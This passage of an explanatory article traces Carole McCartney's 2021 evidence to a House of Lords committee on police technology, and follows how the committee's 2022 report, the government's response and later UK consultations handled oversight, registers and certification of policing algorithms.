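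Her worry about 43 forces choosing alone was partly about who decides what the public wants the police to spend money on. A resident's protection from a badly tested tool should not depend on which force area they live in, though local choice has some merit because police and crime commissioners exist partly to represent local priorities.

The best example McCartney could offer was the West Midlands ethics board, which reviews technologies that the police force proposes to use. She called it "quite a good model" because it had a broad membership and had already been "quite effective". Oswald chaired the board, and members of the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee later attended one of its meetings and received a private briefing on its work.

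McCartney qualified her praise for the board. One force's board cannot supply a national view, and she said she did not know where such a view would come from. The board also only advises, so the chief constable can reject its recommendations. It brings outsiders into the discussion early, which helps with acceptability, but it does not settle who makes a force comply, the problem she had ranked first.

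### Can a police body oversee the police?

Lord Hunt asked how anyone could monitor these technologies when no full list of them existed. McCartney suggested the College of Policing or the NPCC, and called the NPCC her "first go-to". She was "loath" to propose a separate organisation, and had already described the police as "awash" with them. Under her plan, each of the 43 forces would have independent monitors who reported to the NPCC, which would take some national responsibility.

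The NPCC has the advantage that it already deals with every force, and it could start collecting information without an Act of Parliament. In June 2021, the month McCartney spoke, Paul Taylor took up his post as the police's chief scientific adviser. According to written evidence published by UK Parliament, he chairs an investment board that demands "rigorous quality assurance of all proposals". Yet he was also among the police witnesses at the session where the committee heard how few resources forces had for scrutiny.

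The larger problem is independence, because the NPCC is made up of chief constables and would be judging its own members' decisions. It also cannot order any of them to stop using a tool. Making a police body the national overseer is hard to reconcile with the distrust McCartney had expressed minutes earlier. When Baroness Shackleton asked about data falling into the wrong hands, McCartney replied that the question assumed there were right ones, and said people should be concerned "even if it is the police who have this data". She cited the complaints about the Gangs Matrix.

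Her answer also departed from the Nuffield Foundation project she had led, which recommended an independent statutory body for forensic data. She did not explain the change to the committee. Her 2019 evidence suggests that she may have seen little point in creating another regulator after watching others struggle without powers or money. But that is a reason to give a regulator proper powers, not to prefer a police body to an independent one.

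The plan makes more sense if the two jobs stay separate. The NPCC could keep the national record of what forces use, while the independent monitors could decide whether a tool should stay in use and enforce their decisions. McCartney did not propose that power in her answer, and without it the monitors would have the same weakness as the regulators she had criticised. Her later work on forensic genetics put more weight on outsiders. Slides published by the National Academies, a US scientific advisory body, cite a 2023 paper by Wienroth and McCartney in support of "enforceable self-governance", with good external governance "also vital".

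Delacroix said the government could strengthen the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a body outside the police. She noted that the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, was already "rather stretched".

### Deciding what the tools are for

Delacroix also disagreed with McCartney about where to start. Right after McCartney named responsibility as the priority, Delacroix said it was dangerous to move on to legal questions, or to accountability and transparency, before deciding "what we want from these tools". As an example, she cited research suggesting that murders and gun violence can spread through social networks rather like an epidemic. Police could use that pattern to decide whom to watch, but some projects had instead asked communities to nominate mediators, who talked to the people most likely to be drawn into the next round of violence.

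This exposes a gap in McCartney's tests. A surveillance tool could be viable, legitimate and acceptable without anyone having considered whether a mediator would do more good with the same data. Her question about cost-effectiveness comes close, but it is more about comparing ways to spend money than about what the police should be trying to achieve. The first topic in the committee's call for evidence, which UK Parliament published in July, was what new technologies for law enforcement should aim to achieve.

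A national debate about purposes could take years, though, and forces would go on buying tools in the meantime. Delacroix, not McCartney, proposed a step that would not have to wait for that debate. She wanted a national register, an idea from the Law Society's earlier study that the committee later took up. Anyone supplying an algorithm for the justice system would have to deposit it, perhaps with the British Library, and auditors would examine it regularly on the public's behalf. If a company would not allow this, the justice system should not use its product. The register would have addressed the missing list of police technologies more directly than anything McCartney suggested.

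Raab wanted to write rules that would last. He thought separate laws for computers and facial recognition would be a mistake, because the technology changes too fast. General principles last longer but are of little help to an officer on the beat. He proposed regulating purposes and activities, such as predicting a particular kind of crime, whatever technology the police used. Rules on predicting burglary would then still apply after a force replaced its software.

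That approach works less well where the intrusion comes from the technology itself. A camera that scans every passing face needs rules on watchlists and on deleting data, whether the police are looking for a murderer or a missing child. Purposes can also be hard to define, and Raab himself called "law enforcement purpose" a "very fuzzy term". Some combination seems unavoidable, where whether police may use a tool depends on the purpose, and more technical rules govern how they use it.

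The Home Office has since taken the technology as its starting point, opening a consultation in December 2025 on a legal framework for police use of "biometrics, facial recognition and similar technologies". McCartney was one of 13 researchers who signed a response in February 2026, *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use* (Oswald, McCartney and colleagues, 2026).

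## What did the report and the government do with her evidence?

By March 2022 the committee shared most of McCartney's worries about police technology. She had preferred to start with the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), but the committee asked for a new independent regulator with legal powers. The government rejected the regulator and the general legislation that would have supported it. In December 2025 a government of a different party began consulting on a law to cover some police technology.

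### Where the committee agreed with her

The committee found that the 43 forces were already deciding alone which technologies to use, as McCartney had worried they would. It wrote, in a passage quoted by the Law Gazette, that forces and other public bodies were "free to individually commission whatever tools they like". They often knew little about what they were buying, because suppliers insisted on commercial confidentiality. The committee had also heard of "dubious selling practices" and of claims for products that nobody had tested, which fits McCartney's account of companies talking police officers into trying things.

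The report was even closer to McCartney's evidence on testing. The committee found "no minimum scientific or ethical standards" that an AI tool had to meet before the justice system could use it, according to Computer Weekly's *Overhaul of UK police tech needed to prevent abuse*. Most of the public bodies involved lacked the expertise and money to evaluate new equipment properly, and users were "in effect making it up as they go along". Tech Monitor reported that the committee also contrasted police tools with medicines, which go through trials before patients receive them. McCartney had only implied that comparison.

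Where the committee agreed with McCartney, it may have taken the point from someone else. Its warning about "a culture of deference towards new technologies" is almost word for word what Raab said at the June session. Computer Weekly linked the finding on evaluation to comments by another academic, Karen Yeung.

In the part of its report just before the heading *Equality*, the committee relied on other witnesses for its concerns about fair trials. Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, said that defendants may not know which combination of number plate records, facial recognition and predictive software made them suspects. David Spreadborough, a forensic analyst, warned that error correction in CCTV systems could artificially construct parts of a vehicle or a person without the court knowing. The committee wanted precise documentation, expert evaluation and transparency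 wherever an algorithm might have altered evidence. McCartney had talked mainly about whether the people using a tool understood it, while the committee also considered the defendant, who has the most reason to look for mistakes.

The House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee was also more positive about the technology than McCartney, who had described herself as "a bit sceptical". It wrote of "clear benefits" and cited Avon and Somerset Police, who thought data analytics helped staff to make better decisions. The committee presented this as the force's opinion, not as a measured result, and a force's opinion of its own system is not the kind of evidence McCartney had asked for.

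### The remedies it chose

The report's main recommendation was a single national body, established by statute, independent of the police and with its own budget. According to Policing Insight, it would set minimum standards and certify technologies before anyone bought or deployed them. Chief constables could still choose between certified products. In a statement published by UK Parliament, Hamwee compared the certificate to a "kitemark", the British quality mark for consumer goods.

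McCartney had been "loath" to suggest another organisation, and the committee had good reason to share her reluctance, because it thought that the more than 30 existing bodies already duplicated one another's work. It said, in a passage quoted by The Stack, that recent attempts to harmonise them had "further complicated an already crowded institutional landscape", and it called for a thorough review across government departments. A new regulator would simplify the system if it took over work from the existing bodies, but otherwise chief constables would have one more body to consult. The argument for creating it is that it would have independence and powers that the NPCC lacks.

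The committee wanted an Act of Parliament setting out general principles, with detailed regulations beneath it, according to *House of Lords Report questions technology’s role in the justice system*, a summary by the technology trade association techUK. This is one way to address the difficulty Raab had described with general principles. Ministers can replace regulations much faster than Parliament can pass a new Act, but Parliament usually has to accept or reject regulations whole, so peers and MPs would have less say over the details that matter most to the people the technology is used on. A statute would also answer McCartney's complaint about codes of practice that nobody enforces.

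The committee also took up Delacroix's idea of a register. Public bodies would have to enter their algorithms and could face penalties if they refused, according to Legal Futures' *Peers call for national body to regulate use of AI*. The committee proposed to build the register from the Algorithmic Transparency Standard, a government template for public bodies to publish what a tool does and how they use it. Using the standard was voluntary, but the committee wanted to make it compulsory and extend it to all advanced algorithms used in applying the law, SCL reported. Such a register would fill much of the gap McCartney had identified in her first answer, though it could still miss polygraphs and the Gangs Matrix.

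The committee also recommended impact assessments, and scrutiny by specialist ethics committees throughout a tool's use, because certification tests a product before use and a product that passes can still do harm in the wrong setting. For example, software that reliably forecasts burglary in one city may be useless in a rural county where police record few burglaries. The committee urged the government to continue work on a national data ethics body modelled on the West Midlands board, which McCartney had praised.

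It also asked for research into how people use an algorithm's output. Certification makes this research more important, because officers may be less inclined to question a result from an officially approved tool. A badly run scheme could lead people to trust a failing tool, which is what McCartney feared most.

### What the policing minister had told the committee

Ministers' objections were already known. Malthouse and Christophe Prince, the Home Office's director for data and identity, had answered questions on nearly all of these ideas on 12 January 2022. When Hamwee asked how enthusiastic the government was about technology in this field, Malthouse said he could answer in one word, "enormous".

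McCartney had doubted that anyone could give the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee a full picture of the tools police were using, and the government turned out to know little about them. Prince told the committee that the Home Office did not centrally hold evaluations of the facial recognition algorithms forces used, or details of how forces deployed them. Malthouse, the minister in charge of policing, said that if Lancashire Police bought software to predict who was likely to commit murder, the force would not necessarily tell him.

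Malthouse did not see this as a failing. A chief constable answers to the local police and crime commissioner, who answers to local voters, and he thought central scrutiny would be "unwieldy" because forces were trying such varied things. This was his reply to McCartney's first question, about who takes responsibility. But voters cannot judge a commissioner on a tool they have never heard of, and most will not choose a commissioner because of one piece of software. In November 2025 the government announced that it would abolish commissioners in 2028, which will remove the link his answer depended on.

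When Lord Hunt pressed him on whether he was ultimately responsible, Malthouse accepted that he was broadly "responsible for most things", whether he liked it or not, but said he could not remove a chief constable or do anything about a commissioner. The government could change the law or withhold money, but those powers are too broad to stop one force from misusing one program.

He objected to certification because he expected a flood of requests for permission to try things and feared that delay would put forces off new technology altogether. The state already certified speed cameras and Tasers, he said, but those were mature products. He thought police should experiment freely at first, follow guidelines as a technology developed and seek certification once it had proved useful. Some tools would fail and forces would drop them, he said, but "We have to allow them to fail before we jump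 on everything."

Malthouse's fear of being swamped is not very convincing, because a certifying body would receive the requests, not the minister. That body would need to test a widely used product only once, whereas 43 forces might now each try to assess it. Software that suppliers update every few weeks would be harder to certify, since each new version might behave differently. The larger weakness is that his model postpones the strictest checks until after police have used a technology on the public, when, as McCartney had warned, it is hard to withdraw. Malthouse mentioned Greater Manchester Police's internal software system, which he called "a terrible problem and a headache" for the force.

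Baroness Primarolo asked him how the government could know that data analytics helped without testing it properly. He agreed that everything had to be evaluated, then described Operation Orochi, in which the Metropolitan Police used phone data to link drug dealers to the disposable phones they used to run their business. He said police had arrested more than 7,400 people, and over 90 per cent of those who reached court pleaded guilty, often on the phone evidence alone. But he did not think he needed "an academic evaluation to prove that is working".

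This is the kind of success story McCartney had warned about in June, though Orochi is a better example than the capture of a single murderer. Linking a phone to a person produces evidence that a defence lawyer can challenge, and a high rate of guilty pleas is some sign that the evidence was strong. But arrests and pleas do not show whether fewer drugs reached Norwich or Andover, or whether the gangs recruited new dealers. They also can't be used to judge a program that scores people on what they might do next, where there may be no trial to test the result.

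He gave a similar assurance about racial bias, saying that tests had found no detectable bias in the facial recognition algorithm. Prince named the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as the tester. Such tests are useful, but they cannot show how an algorithm performs with a particular force's cameras, watchlist and crowds. Less than 18 months earlier, the Court of Appeal had faulted South Wales Police for failing to check this itself.

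He expected suppliers' commercial secrets to cause problems for the register, though he thought a defendant's right to test the evidence would override them. He supported local ethics committees but responded to the idea of a national one by asking, "are we not the national ethics committee?", meaning Parliament. Parliament can decide what police may do in general, but it has no practical way to examine each force's purchases, and someone has to tell it that a problem exists.

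Baroness Chakrabarti pointed out that statute limits ordinary police powers such as arrest and search, and asked why more intrusive technologies should be different. Malthouse said that his party's manifesto had promised a satisfactory framework for police technology and that he agreed with the aspiration, but he was not sure existing principles fell short. He thought the courts would catch errors, but he also raised the Post Office scandal, in which the courts convicted innocent branch managers because people believed a computer system could not be wrong.

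### The government response

The government replied on 23 June 2022 in its *Government Response to the Report "Technology rules?"*. It stayed close to Malthouse's position and rejected the main structural recommendations because it considered existing law and oversight broadly adequate.

| McCartney, June 2021 | The committee, March 2022 | Ministers, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can say what technology police are using | A compulsory register of algorithms, with penalties | Encourage openness, without compelling police to register tools |
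| Police "trials" are not scientific trials | National standards, and certification before use | Certify mature products, but leave forces free to experiment |
| Nobody is clearly responsible; look first to the NPCC | A new independent body created by statute | Chief constables are responsible, and answer locally |
| Codes achieve nothing unless someone enforces them | An Act setting principles, with detailed regulations | Existing laws already supply the principles |
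| The West Midlands ethics board is "quite a good model" | Specialist ethics committees and a national body | Local committees are welcome, but not a statutory national one |

In a letter dated 6 July 2022, Baroness Hamwee wrote back to Priti Patel, the Home Secretary, and used the word "disheartened". Baroness Ludford, a fellow Liberal Democrat, later quoted the word in the Lords.

### The Lords debate

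The Lords debated the report on 28 November 2022, by which time both Patel and Malthouse had left their posts. Six days earlier, the Alan Turing Institute had hosted a workshop on the report's findings, according to the Justice and Home Affairs Committee's list of publications for the inquiry. The debate took place in Grand Committee, which sits outside the main chamber and does not hold votes.

Ludford called the report "both powerful and shocking" and said it was overdue, according to Hansard. She returned to the lack of minimum standards and the government's reasons for leaving things largely as they were. Primarolo, who had asked McCartney about a prohibition and Malthouse about evaluation, also objected that forces were assessing technology out of public view. She recalled that the evidence had been complex and "at times, contradictory", according to Hansard.

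Lord Sharpe of Epsom replied for the Home Office. He thanked the committee for a "thoughtful and insightful report", supported transparency and opposed a statutory ethics panel, according to Hansard. Supporting transparency without requiring it lets each police force decide whether to be transparent, and forces have less reason to volunteer information when they have more to explain.

### What has happened since

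In February 2024 the government announced that central government departments would have to use the transparency standard, but it did not require police forces to do so. The requirement could therefore cover a Home Office algorithm for flagging sham marriages, but not a police force's risk score.

A later report published by the UK Government described muddled arrangements for ethics advice in policing. A study of local police ethics committees found that someone from inside the force chaired almost half of them, and that few chose their chair through open applications. In September 2023 an NPCC representative told a forum of the Home Office's Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group that there were also four regional committees and a national one. Their members generally lacked the technical expertise to advise on new technology or complex data, so few committees could have done what McCartney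 admired in the West Midlands.

Malthouse's faith in the courts has also come into question. English law presumes that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary, and that presumption helped to convict the Post Office managers. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on how courts should treat evidence generated by software. McCartney and Oswald were among five academics who replied jointly in April, in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence* (Lawal, Paul and colleagues, 2025). If a court presumes that the machine is right, a defendant who cannot examine how it works has little chance of showing otherwise.

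A Home Office white paper on police reform also proposed a National Police Service, which a Lords committee examining forensic science welcomed as an opportunity to overhaul that field, according to the barristers' chambers Mountford Chambers. A national service could buy technology for every force and keep a complete list of it. This would deal with McCartney's worry about 43 separate decisions, but a police body would still be judging police tools.

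In the consultation it opened in December 2025, the Home Office accepted that a dedicated legal framework may be needed, which is closer to the committee's position than anything ministers offered in 2022. The response McCartney signed in February 2026 was one of several from academics. Brunel University's *Written Evidence* lists another, by Asress Gikay, dated 13 February. But a law confined to biometrics and similar technologies could exclude programs that use arrest records to score a person's risk of reoffending, because they don't need a face or fingerprint. Those programs would then still be without a dedicated legal framework, as the committee found in 2022.
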